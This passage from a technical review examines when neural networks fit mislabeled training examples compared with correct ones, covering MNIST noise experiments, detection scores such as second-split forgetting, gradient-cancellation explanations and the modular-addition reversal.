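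The network began to memorize at almost the same time whether it had 12,000 wrong labels or 48,000. M reached 10% between epochs 10.3 and 12.0 across all noise rates. Part of this variation comes from the chance level, which is higher at 80% noise because the network makes more mistakes. The chance-corrected score reached 10% between epochs 11.1 and 12.0.

Baygorrea and Gomes don't explain why the onset stays constant. One possibility is that a network must train on a wrong label a certain number of times before it can override what it learned from the correctly labeled images. Each image appears once per epoch whatever the noise rate, so the onset would then fall at the same epoch. However, every run used 60,000 images and therefore 235 weight updates per epoch, so we can't tell from these runs whether the onset depends on how many times the network has trained on each image or on the total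 number of updates. Training on subsets of different sizes would separate the two.

Baygorrea and Gomes also found that the peak came earlier at higher noise rates on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, and on MNIST with three changes to the training method, so the trend was not limited to digits or to Adam. The late part of the memorization phase varied more. On Fashion-MNIST with 80% noise, M reached 90% within 200 epochs in only one run out of ten. On MNIST, none of the table's runs with wrong labels reached interpolation, and extending training to 400 epochs at 80% noise raised M only from 0.962 to 0.975. But with plain mini-batch gradient descent with momentum, every run reached interpolation within 200 epochs.

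### Predictions that match neither label

At 80% noise, many corrupted images went through a stage between R and M in which the network predicted neither their true class nor their given label. The share of these predictions peaked at 36% around epoch 16, when M was somewhere between 10% and 50%, and fell to 3% by epoch 200. The final M was 96.2%, so the network still assigned about 1% of the corrupted images to their true class.

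Neither R nor M alone would reveal this stage. A researcher who measured only M at epoch 16 might assume that the network still predicted the true class for all the other corrupted images, when it had stopped doing so for many of them before learning their wrong labels. A likely reason is interference between similar images. At 80% noise, a handwritten 7 resembles many other images whose labels are spread across the digits. Updates that fit the wrong labels of those images also shift the prediction for this 7, usually towards a class that is neither "7" nor its own label. This would also help to explain why test accuracy starts to fall several epochs before M reaches 10%, since test images are not in the training set and their predictions change only as a side effect of fitting other images.

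The MNIST runs are the clearest record of the sequence, but they come from favourable conditions. An MLP can learn to recognize most digits within an epoch or so, which leaves a wide interval before memorization starts. A network that needs many epochs to tell cats from dogs may still be learning the classes when M begins to rise, so the two phases would overlap. The noise was artificial and independent of the image, so the wrong labels contained no pattern that the network could learn early. Pair-flip noise and full corruption gave different early trajectories even in this small network. Each of the ten runs had its own starting weights and its own set of wrong labels, so the spread between runs does not separate their effects.

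### Larger networks, text and arithmetic

*Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) varied the noise rate from 0 to 60% with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-34, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. It tracked the effective rank of the last layer's gradients, which is roughly the number of different directions in which individual examples pull that layer's weights. The effective rank rises while a network memorizes wrong labels and falls afterwards. Its peak grew with the noise rate, from about 29 with clean labels to 97 at 60% noise. More noise therefore produced a stronger sign of memorization in a deeper network trained on photographs, but the height of the peak does not show whether memorization begins at the same point in training at every noise rate.

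Pre-trained networks, which have learned from other data first, can behave differently. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports accuracy on the corrupted examples while BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, learned to find names in CoNLL03 news articles. BERT went through a long "settling" phase without overfitting, then quickly memorized the wrong labels. Two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, showed the same pattern, but a pre-trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 started to memorize at once. The paper attributes BERT's long pause mostly to pre-training. The ResNet was pre-trained too, so pre-training alone can't explain the difference, which might come from the type of data, the task or the network.

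In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) applied the split between clean and corrupted examples to addition, a task with an exact rule. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a wrong answer. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct sum, so the network could not match any of it by adding correctly. They then scored the first digit of the network's answer on the clean training examples, on new additions, and on the corrupted examples against both the wrong and the correct answer.

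By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly 100% of the corrupted additions, though it had never seen their correct answers. During this stage, its accuracy on the corrupted additions closely matched its accuracy on new ones. R began to fall and M began to rise only after step 5,000. By the end, the network reproduced almost all the wrong answers and still solved almost all the new additions. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2% and 10% wrong answers, and on a second task that required combining two facts about invented people.

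Final accuracy on new additions was nearly perfect, whereas in the MNIST runs even 20% noise lowered accuracy by 12 points. The two results are hard to compare directly because the addition experiment had a much lower noise rate and addition has a rule that fits every clean example exactly. The first digit of the sum is also the easiest to learn, because the first digits of the two numbers nearly determine it. The experiment does show that fitting correct labels before memorizing wrong ones is not limited to images or to networks built for them.

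Du and colleagues don't claim that networks always learn general rules first. They cite grokking, in which a network fits its training set long before it can solve new examples. Most demonstrations of grokking use correct labels, so M isn't defined for them. But these demonstrations show that a network can memorize examples before it finds the rule behind them. Such a network would have no general knowledge to help it resist a wrong label.

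## Mislabeled examples compared with difficult correct ones

The averages M and R don't show how often a network learns an unusual but correctly labeled image later than an ordinary mislabeled one. To find out, researchers track every training example and compare the clean examples with the corrupted ones.

### Overlap in the loss

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take a score s that should be higher for wrong labels, such as the loss, and draw one corrupted and one clean example at random. The AUROC is the chance that the corrupted example has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

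$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{corrupted}} > s_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{corrupted}} = s_{\text{clean}}).$$

A value of 1 means every corrupted example scores above every clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the clean examples tend to score higher.

Baygorrea and Gomes calculated the AUROC for their MNIST runs with uniform noise. They scored each image by its loss against its given label, averaged over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs.

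| Noise rate | First 10 epochs | First 25 epochs | First 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.722 |

The separation is almost perfect over the first 10 epochs, because a wrong label contradicts what the network has learned about the digit and so produces a large loss. M then rises, passing 50% around epoch 20. A memorized example has a low loss, like a clean one, so later epochs dilute the early difference.

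Dilution alone doesn't explain the steep fall at 80% noise, since M passes 50% only about five epochs later than at 20% noise. The early difference in loss between clean and corrupted examples is also smaller at 80%. Suppose a network has learned how often each label occurs for each digit, but nothing about individual images. At 20% noise, it gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and each wrong class about 0.022, so the loss is 0.22 on clean examples and 3.8 on corrupted ones. At 80% noise, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.089, and the losses are 1.6 and 2.4. Chance differences in when the network fits each image can easily obscure such a small gap.

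Scores that ignore the given label identify corrupted images better when computed over more epochs, at least when there is little noise. At 20% noise, the variance of an image's predicted probabilities across epochs had an AUROC of 0.619 over the first 10 epochs and 0.969 over the first 50. The later epochs are necessary because corrupted images stand out only when the network switches from predicting their true class to predicting the given label. At 80% noise, the best score that ignores the label reached only 0.659 over 50 epochs.

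MNIST is an easy test, however. Few of its digits are hard to read, so few clean examples have a high loss early in training.

### Correct examples that networks learn late

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measured learning time directly, as the first epoch after which the network's prediction always matches the given label. They changed 10% of the labels to a wrong class and trained a small ResNet. The AUROC for separating wrong labels from correct ones by learning time was 0.973 on MNIST, but 0.740 on CIFAR-10 and 0.700 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes. This means that for a random pair of CIFAR-10 images, one mislabeled and one correctly labeled, the network learns the wrong label first about a quarter of the time.

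Part of this overlap comes from how learning time is measured. A single late prediction that differs from the given label resets an example's learning time, and learning times correlated at only 0.52 between runs with different random seeds. When Maini and colleagues instead counted the epochs in which the prediction matched the given label, the AUROC rose to 0.900 on CIFAR-10 and 0.899 on CIFAR-100. The remaining overlap is harder to attribute to chance.

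They then tested two reasons why a network might learn a correct example late. The first was the example's complexity. They merged MNIST and CIFAR-10 into one training set and mislabeled 10% of the images from each. The network learned many of the correctly labeled photographs no sooner than the mislabeled images. Learning time distinguished photographs from digits but did not show which photographs were mislabeled.

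The second reason was rarity. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 broader categories of five classes each. The researchers trained a network to predict the broader category and varied the size of the five classes within each category from 500 images down to 32. To separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty, they repeated the experiment with 20 random choices of images and of which classes were large. Learning time depended strongly on class size, and the network learned the rare classes last. The experiment shows that rarity delays learning, but it compared only correct examples, so it doesn't show how many rare examples a network learns later than wrong labels.

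### Forgetting events

A network can also fit an example and later stop fitting it. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, define a forgetting event as a prediction that matches the given label at one check but not at the next. Checking every image after every update would take too long, so they checked each image only when it appeared in a mini-batch, which gives a lower bound on the number of forgetting events. They call an example unforgettable if the network fits it at some point and never forgets it afterwards.

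"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" (Toneva et al., 2019) describes an experiment that trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomly changed. It counted forgetting events, in which the network misclassifies an image it had previously classified correctly. The images with the most forgetting events were mislabeled, and no mislabeled image was "unforgettable", meaning learned at some point and never forgotten afterward. The same images had far fewer forgetting events when they kept their original labels, so the wrong labels caused the difference.

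Networks also forget correctly labeled images during training. With the original labels, only 31% of the CIFAR-10 training images were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 92% for MNIST. The unforgettable images were typical ones, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten had unusual features. Toneva and colleagues also kept the labels unchanged and added heavy random noise to the pixels of 20% of the images. The forgetting events for these images were distributed much like those for mislabeled images. A high count therefore suggests that an image has little in common with other images that have the same label, either because the label is wrong or because the image is unusual.

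The number of forgetting events also depends on when the network first fits an example. Maini and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.580 for forgetting events on CIFAR-10 and only 0.377 on MNIST, where clean images tended to have more events than corrupted ones. They suggest that a network may first fit a wrong label so late that it has little time left to forget it. Their runs stopped once training accuracy had stayed at 100% for five epochs, or after 100 epochs at most. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and ranked examples that the network never fitted as the most forgotten. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement.

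### The influence-based memorization score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used a definition of memorization that doesn't refer to time. They asked whether a network would predict an example's label if that example were missing from the training set. For example i with input $x_i$ and given label $\tilde{y}_i$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}_i \mid i \text{ in training set}) - P(\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}_i \mid i \text{ left out}),$$

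where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. An ordinary truck scores near 0, because a network that has seen other trucks predicts "truck" anyway. A truck labeled "automobile" scores near 1 if networks predict "automobile" only when they have trained on that very image.

Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Every image was in the training set of about 70% of the networks and missing from the rest, so they could estimate all the scores from the same runs. Leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn, and repeating the training often enough to estimate each score, would have taken millions of runs.

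Feldman and Zhang found that 18,099 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images scored above 0.25, and about 32% of ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more. Among the examples they inspected, those with scores near 1 were a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabeled images. They added no wrong labels of their own and judged the images by eye, so they report no AUROC and no count of how many high-scoring images were mislabeled.

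Many of the high-scoring images must have had useful labels, though. Removing the ImageNet images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorized training images that strongly raised accuracy on particular test images of the same class. Removing these training images cut accuracy on the matching test images from 72% to 45%, whereas removing mislabeled images would rarely lower accuracy in this way.

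The score doesn't measure when a network learns an example, but it points to a limit on using training records to tell mislabeled examples from difficult correct ones. If a dataset contains only one image of an unusual kind of truck, no other image confirms or contradicts its label, and a network has to memorize that label whether it is right or wrong.

### Second-split forgetting

Late learning and a high memorization score can each mean either a wrong label or a rare correct example. Maini and colleagues separated these cases better by looking at what happens after the network has fitted everything. Their procedure has three steps:

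1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train on the first until the network fits all its labels.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. For each example in the first half, record the epoch after which the prediction never again matches its given label. This is its second-split forgetting time.

The network should quickly stop predicting the wrong label for a mislabeled truck, because the second half of the data contains many ordinary trucks labeled "truck", and training on them moves the prediction back towards the true class. A rare correct example has few or no similar examples in the second half, so little pushes its prediction away from the right label. Maini and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained on idealized data forgets mislabeled examples first and rare ones only after much longer training.

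The table compares AUROCs with 10% of labels wrong. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Learning time | Epochs matching the label | Forgetting events | Second-split forgetting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.377 | 0.997 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.781 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.580 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.300 | 0.865 |

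Second-split forgetting time identified mislabeled photographs much better than learning time did, though on CIFAR-100 a simple count of the epochs in which the network's prediction matched the given label did better still. In the merged digits and photographs, forgetting time separated mislabeled images from complex correct ones that the network had learned equally late. In the experiment with rare subgroups, it depended very little on subgroup size. The method requires a suitable learning rate in the second stage, because at a very small rate a large network can learn the second half of the data without forgetting the first.

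Two examples that a network learns in the same epoch can differ in how well the rest of the data supports their labels. So if a network learns an example late, that is weak evidence that its label is wrong, even when mislabeled examples as a group are learned last.

### Marking joints in videos of infants

Cardinale, Proietti and colleagues (2026) tested the comparison outside classification, in pose estimation. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* used 5,456 video frames of preterm infants in which doctors had marked joints and other body points, called keypoints. A network learns to map each keypoint's location, and its loss is the mean squared difference between its map and the annotated one. The researchers shifted between 3% and 21% of the keypoints by random distances and trained three types of network for 210 epochs.

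The researchers recorded each keypoint's loss after every epoch, then measured how far it fell relative to its size and how long after its maximum it reached its minimum. The loss for correct keypoints typically fell steadily and reached its minimum late, while the loss for shifted keypoints often fell little and moved irregularly. A score based on these two measurements separated shifted from correct keypoints with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98, compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the loss at a single point in training. The networks fitted correct keypoints better than wrong ones, but the results don't show a later phase in which the networks memorized the wrong positions.

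When errors are rare, even a method with a high AUROC can flag many correct examples. In the setting with 3% wrong keypoints, grouping the keypoints by the two numbers flagged 91% of the wrong ones and 4.8% of the correct ones for one network. Out of 10,000 keypoints, that is about 274 wrong and 466 correct, so only 37% of the flagged keypoints were wrong. Cardinale and colleagues suggest that hard or ambiguous keypoints cause the false alarms. That may explain which correct keypoints the method flagged, but the percentage is low mainly because correct keypoints outnumbered wrong ones by 32 to 1.

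The follow-up *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that squared-error loss does not separate wrong keypoints from correct ones that are hard to locate, for example because of motion blur or a hidden limb. The paper recasts the task as classification, in which a network is given a marked point and predicts which joint it is and on which side of the body. The researchers measured how much the loss distributions of correct and shifted keypoints overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over training. With squared error, the overlap rose from 0.45 at 10% noise to 0.62 at 40%. With cross-entropy on the new task, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.28. The two methods also differed in network and length of training, so the change of loss may not explain all of the difference.

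Separation was weaker on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with varied poses, clothing and backgrounds. Ankles were the hardest keypoints to sort, probably because they are often blurred or hidden. The original method worked better on recordings of surgical instruments and X-rays of the head than on the infants. In all these tests, the researchers chose at random which keypoints to corrupt. Human annotators make more mistakes on ambiguous inputs, so their errors would probably be harder to distinguish from difficult correct examples. The experiments on images and keypoints therefore support the claim that networks fit correct examples before mislabeled ones on average, with more exceptions in datasets where many correct examples are rare or hard to recognize.

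## Gradient measurements and the full-batch runs in which the order reverses

Losses and predictions show only the order in which a network fits labels. To find out what causes that order, researchers measure gradients, which describe how each training example would change the weights. Gradients explain why networks usually fit correct labels first, and they help to explain runs on an arithmetic task in which wrong labels were fitted first.

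### How clean and corrupted examples pull on the weights

The gradient of one example's loss contains one number per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent moves the weights the other way. In full-batch training the update adds up the gradients of all n examples, so it splits exactly into a clean part and a corrupted part:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\left(\sum_{i \notin C} g_i + \sum_{i \in C} g_i\right),$$

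where η is the learning rate, $g_i$ the gradient of example i and C the set of corrupted examples.

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, used this split to explain the usual order. With two classes, labeled 0 and 1, the gradient of an example is

$$g_i = \left(f(x_i) - \tilde{y}_i\right)\nabla h(x_i).$$

Here f is the probability that the network assigns to class 1, which it computes from the score h. The factor ∇h depends on the image but not on its label. The factor in brackets is the prediction error, and its sign depends on the label. A handwritten 7 labeled "7" and a similar 7 labeled "9" therefore pull the weights in nearly opposite directions.

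This works only if images of the same class have similar ∇h. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin proved that similar inputs have similar ∇h in very wide two-layer networks before training. They also found that, in an untrained network on two MNIST digits, the summed gradient of each digit's corrupted examples pointed almost 180 degrees away from that of its clean examples. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the gradients of correctly labeled examples were more aligned with one another than those of corrupted examples.

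### Cancellation and how it ends

Before training, f is about 0.5 for every image, so all the errors are the same size and the lengths of the gradient's two parts depend only on how many examples each contains. With 40% of the labels wrong, the clean part is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as long as the corrupted part. Their sum points in the same direction as it would if every label were correct, but it is a fifth as long, so the wrong labels slow training down. The loss falls on clean examples and rises on corrupted ones, because the network is moving towards the true classes of both.

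This advantage uses itself up. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability p on every image. The error is then 1 − p on a clean example and p on a corrupted one, and the two parts balance when

$$0.6\,(1-p) = 0.4\,p, \quad \text{or} \quad p = 0.6.$$

At that point the network still predicts the true class for every image, so R is 1 and M is 0, but the gradient shared by images of a class has disappeared. Further training can lower the loss only by using details that distinguish one image from another, which is how Liu and colleagues' linear classifier memorized its wrong labels.

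Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin tracked the ratio of the two parts while training a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, in batches of 256, to tell 7s from 9s. They give the noise rate as both 30% and 40%, but the starting ratio of about 1.5 fits 40%. The ratio fell steadily and reached about 1 at or before the point of best test accuracy. Until then, the error on the corrupted images, measured against their given labels, rose from 50% towards 100%. Afterwards it fell as the network memorized them.

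They saw the same course with all ten MNIST digits at 30% noise and with CIFAR-10 at 40%, using convolutional networks and batches of 512. With ten classes the clean part has a much larger lead. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the error in the score for the true class is 0.9 on a clean image and only 0.1 on a corrupted one. The starting ratio for N classes and noise rate r is therefore

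$$\frac{(N-1)(1-r)}{r},$$

which is 13.5 for ten classes at 40% noise. At 80% it is still 2.25, which fits the MNIST runs by Baygorrea and Gomes in which the network learned the true classes first even at that rate.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the corrupted part of the gradient stays exactly opposite to the clean part throughout the early stage of training. It applies to full-batch gradient descent, and Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin extend it to mini-batches large enough to contain mostly correct labels. So on data where images of a class resemble one another, the mechanism predicts that networks fit correct labels first, whatever the batch size.

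### Fisher rank inflation

Once the shared pull has gone, different images should pull the weights in many different directions. Bathula and Joshi measured this spread with the effective rank, whose peak grew with the noise rate in their ResNet-18 runs. They used only the gradient of the last layer, which is cheap to compute:

$$g_i = (\hat{p}_i - e_{\tilde{y}_i}) \otimes z_i.$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ lists the predicted probabilities, $e_{\tilde{y}_i}$ has a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere, and $z_i$ contains the activations that enter the last layer, plus a constant 1 for the bias terms. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of the first list multiplies every entry of the second. Bathula and Joshi subtracted the average gradient and found the principal directions along which the rest varied. If direction k accounts for a share $q_k$ of the variation, the effective rank is

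$$\exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right).$$

Variation spread equally over ten directions gives a value of 10, and variation along a single direction gives 1.

In a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, the effective rank rose from early in training, peaked at epoch 40 and then fell. Bathula and Joshi call this pattern Fisher rank inflation. Over five runs, the peak came on average at epoch 52 for this network, 66 for a smaller convolutional network and 101 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The rise often began before test accuracy dropped, though for the vision transformer this depended on the thresholds used to date the two events.

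To see which examples caused the spread, they removed one example at a time at the peak and recomputed the rank. In ResNet-18, 95 of the 100 examples that raised the rank most were corrupted, although only half of the labels were wrong. The count was 69 in the vision transformer and 94 with CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators.

A further comparison shows that an image's difficulty alone doesn't raise the rank. Corrupted examples whose labels ResNet-18 had already memorized raised it by 0.075 each on average, while ordinary clean examples raised it by 0.005 and clean examples with a high loss lowered it slightly.

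The effective rank rises and falls during memorization, but it is a poor indicator of when memorization happens because it also rises when every label is correct. Bathula and Joshi compared its timing with the drop in test accuracy, not with M. Their theory shows how wrong labels can raise the rank at a given moment and why individual examples matter less later, but it doesn't derive the fall, which has only been observed.

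### Modular addition, where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the main counterexample to the usual order. Their task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and drew each wrong label uniformly from the 112 wrong answers.

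The network had one hidden layer with 17 to 4,097 units. It received each number through a separate input unit, so nothing in the input encoded that 6 follows 5. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which one epoch is one update.

Accuracy on the corrupted examples (M) rose before accuracy on the clean ones. This happened with Adam, AdamW (a version of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step) and Muon (a newer method designed for hidden layers). The difference in speed was not drastic, but it was larger at lower noise rates. It appeared in networks too small to fit all the wrong labels as well as in larger ones that could. The large networks soon fitted both groups completely, but showed grokking on new pairs.

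These runs have no early-learning phase. Chance cannot explain this result, because a network that ignored the individual wrong labels would match fewer than 1% of them.

*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) had already reported an unusual sequence on addition modulo 97, also with full-batch training. With suitable regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training labels and new pairs. It then unlearned the wrong labels and gave the correct answers for the mislabeled pairs. M thus rose and then fell, and R did the opposite of what it does in image experiments.

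### Why a small corrupted group is not enough

Liu and Lu explain the reversal by comparing how much an average example in each group gains from an update. Let $L_c$ and $L_n$ be the total losses of the clean and corrupted ("noisy") examples, and $n_c$ and $n_n$ the numbers of examples. For a small step, the loss of each group falls in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with the whole gradient. Per example, this gives

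$$s_c = \frac{\langle \nabla L_c,\, \nabla L_c + \nabla L_n \rangle}{n_c}, \qquad s_n = \frac{\langle \nabla L_n,\, \nabla L_c + \nabla L_n \rangle}{n_n}.$$

They found that at the start of training, the inner product of the two groups' gradients was negative, so the gradients partly opposed each other, but $s_c$ and $s_n$ were both positive. They argue that $s_n$ is larger because the corrupted group is small, which gives each of its examples a stronger push.

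Group size alone can't do this. A small $n_n$ shrinks the denominator of $s_n$, but fewer examples also produce a smaller total gradient. Writing $\bar{g}_c$ and $\bar{g}_n$ for the average gradients makes the effect visible:

$$s_c = n_c \lVert \bar{g}_c \rVert^2 + n_n \langle \bar{g}_c, \bar{g}_n \rangle, \qquad s_n = n_n \lVert \bar{g}_n \rVert^2 + n_c \langle \bar{g}_c, \bar{g}_n \rangle.$$

For example, with 80 clean and 20 corrupted examples, average gradients of length 1 and an inner product of −0.1 between them, $s_c$ is 80 − 2 = 78 and $s_n$ is 20 − 8 = 12. $s_n$ is lower because the smaller corrupted group contributes less to the update and the larger clean group opposes it more. With the same inner product, $s_n$ would exceed $s_c$ only if the average corrupted gradient were more than twice as long as the clean one.

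An average gradient is long when the individual gradients point in similar directions and short when their directions are unrelated. If all the gradients were unrelated and equally long, each example would benefit only from its own contribution to the update. The squared length of a group's average gradient would then be inversely proportional to the group's size, and $s_c$ and $s_n$ would be equal at any noise rate. The order therefore depends on which group's examples benefit more from the gradients of the other training examples.

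On photographs, the gradients of correctly labeled examples clearly agree early in training, because thousands of correctly labeled trucks change the weights in similar ways. Modular addition lacks this early agreement. Two different pairs with the same sum never have the same number in the same position. For example, if 5 + 10 and 5 + b both give 15, then b is 10. Because the inputs have no position in common, the condition that makes the gradients from wrong labels cancel doesn't hold.

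Learning the correct answer for one pair can help the network with another only after it develops an internal representation in which the two pairs are similar. Accuracy on new pairs rises late, so the network may at first fit correct answers as if they were as arbitrary as wrong ones. Nobody has tested this interpretation directly. It would explain why correct labels have no early lead, but not why they fall behind.

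Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a group that includes Liu and Lu, supply a possible reason. Two examples that share a number also share some input weights, so they help each other early on if they have the same label. Correctly labeled examples that share a number never do. A randomly labeled example sometimes matches one of its neighbours by accident. If the training set contains all the pairs, the expected number of such matches per example is

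$$2r\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \text{ for clean examples}, \qquad 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \text{ for corrupted ones}.$$

With 113 classes and 10% noise, a clean example has about 0.2 matches and a corrupted one has about 2. At 50% noise, a clean example has 1 match and a corrupted one still has 2. The difference is largest when there is little noise, as in Liu and Lu's runs. Wang and colleagues also trained a similar network on 80% of the pairs, and in the first 100 epochs its loss fell faster on the corrupted examples at almost every noise rate. Their derivation assumes small initial weights and covers only the start of training.

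In Du and colleagues' experiments with ordinary addition, networks still fit correct labels before wrong ones, so arithmetic alone does not reverse the order. In ordinary addition, sums of similar size usually begin with the same digit, so learning one correct example can help a network fit others that share a number with it.

### The MNIST check

Liu and Lu also trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, again with full-batch updates. After the first epoch, accuracy was higher on the corrupted examples than on the clean ones, which they took as a sign that the reversal extends beyond modular arithmetic.

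The comparison requires the chance level of M, which is (1 − A)/9 if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits and the network treats both groups alike. Here A is the accuracy on clean examples. The last column of the table lists this chance level.

| Noise rate | Epoch | Accuracy on clean examples | M | Chance level of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
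| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

All four values of M are close to chance. After one update, the network classified fewer than 3% of the clean digits correctly, much worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Under this kind of noise, any ten-class network with accuracy below 10% will score higher on the corrupted examples than on the clean ones, even if it has memorized nothing. The first epoch is therefore very weak evidence of early memorization. By the second epoch, the network classified nearly half of the clean digits correctly while M was still at chance, which is the usual order.

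### Separating batch size from the task

Liu and Lu suggest that the reversal depends on full-batch training. Every full-batch update includes all the corrupted examples, so the pull towards their labels repeats from one update to the next. Mini-batches contain different corrupted examples, so what helps with one batch may not help with another. Liu and Lu argue this without reporting matching mini-batch runs. The argument is weaker when the learning rate is small, because the mini-batch updates in an epoch then add up to nearly the same change as several full-batch steps, and the average pull of each group remains.

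Doshi and colleagues varied the batch size on modular addition. With smaller batches, the network gave the right answer for more of the mislabeled examples, even without explicit regularization. But this result shows how many wrong labels the network had memorized by the end of training, not whether it fitted the correct or the wrong labels first. They also kept the number of epochs roughly equal and changed the learning rate with the batch size, so the small-batch runs differed in number of updates and step size too.

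A clearer test would use both full-batch and mini-batch training on modular addition and on MNIST, with the same type of network, optimizer and noise rate throughout. Researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and compare clean accuracy with chance-corrected M after equal numbers of updates. Counting in epochs could hide the effect, because with about 6,400 training pairs and batches of 64, the first 200 updates take only two epochs.

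If the network fitted wrong labels first on modular addition at both batch sizes, and on MNIST at neither, the task would explain the reversal. If it did so on both tasks but only with full-batch training, batch size would explain it. If it did so only on modular addition with full-batch training, the reversal would depend on both. In the second epoch of Liu and Lu's MNIST runs, the network fitted correct labels first with full-batch training, which is already evidence that full-batch training alone does not cause the reversal.

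## Synthetic noise of different kinds

Datasets with the same noise rate can differ in which images are mislabeled and which wrong labels those images get. Most of the image experiments described so far used uniform noise, under which any particular wrong label is rare. At a noise rate of 40%, a handwritten 4 has a 60% chance of keeping the label "4" and a 4.4% chance of getting the label "9". Other researchers have kept the noise rate fixed and changed how the wrong labels are produced. Their results suggest that, in general, the better the input predicts a wrong label, the sooner a network fits it.

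To compare types of noise, let q be the probability that an image of a given kind carries one particular wrong label. With N classes and noise rate r, q is r/(N − 1) under uniform noise and r under pair-flip noise. When the noise depends on the image, q can approach 1 for ambiguous images even if the overall noise rate is low.

### Pair-flip noise

Baygorrea and Gomes trained their MNIST network ten times at each of four rates of pair-flip noise, which relabels part of each digit class as the next digit (9 becomes 0). They planned these runs after seeing their main results and treat them as exploratory. The table shows them alongside the runs with uniform noise. "Corrected M" is the chance-corrected score.

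| Noise | q | M after one epoch | Chance level of M | M reaches 10% (epoch) | Corrected M reaches 10% (epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Uniform, 40% | 0.044 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Uniform, 60% | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Uniform, 80% | 0.089 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| Pair-flip, 10% | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
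| Pair-flip, 20% | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Pair-flip, 30% | 0.30 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Pair-flip, 40% | 0.40 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The chance level is high at 40% pair-flip noise partly because the network often mistakes a digit for the next one. If it has learned how often each label goes with each kind of digit, it gives a typical 4 probabilities of about 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5". These are close enough that a slightly unusual shape can change the prediction to "5". Under uniform noise at the same rate, each wrong class has a probability of only about 0.044, so such variation rarely changes the prediction.

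The other reason is that every such mistake on a corrupted image counts towards M. All the mislabeled 4s are labeled "5", so whenever the network classifies one as a 5, its prediction matches the given label. Under uniform noise, only about one in nine mislabeled 4s is labeled "5", so most mistakes don't match the given label.

There are 24,000 corrupted images at this rate, and the network matches the wrong labels of about 5,040 of them after one epoch. If it had treated clean and corrupted images alike, it would still have matched about 4,660. The excess is roughly 380 images, and the corrected score is

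$$\frac{0.210 - 0.194}{1 - 0.194} \approx 0.02.$$

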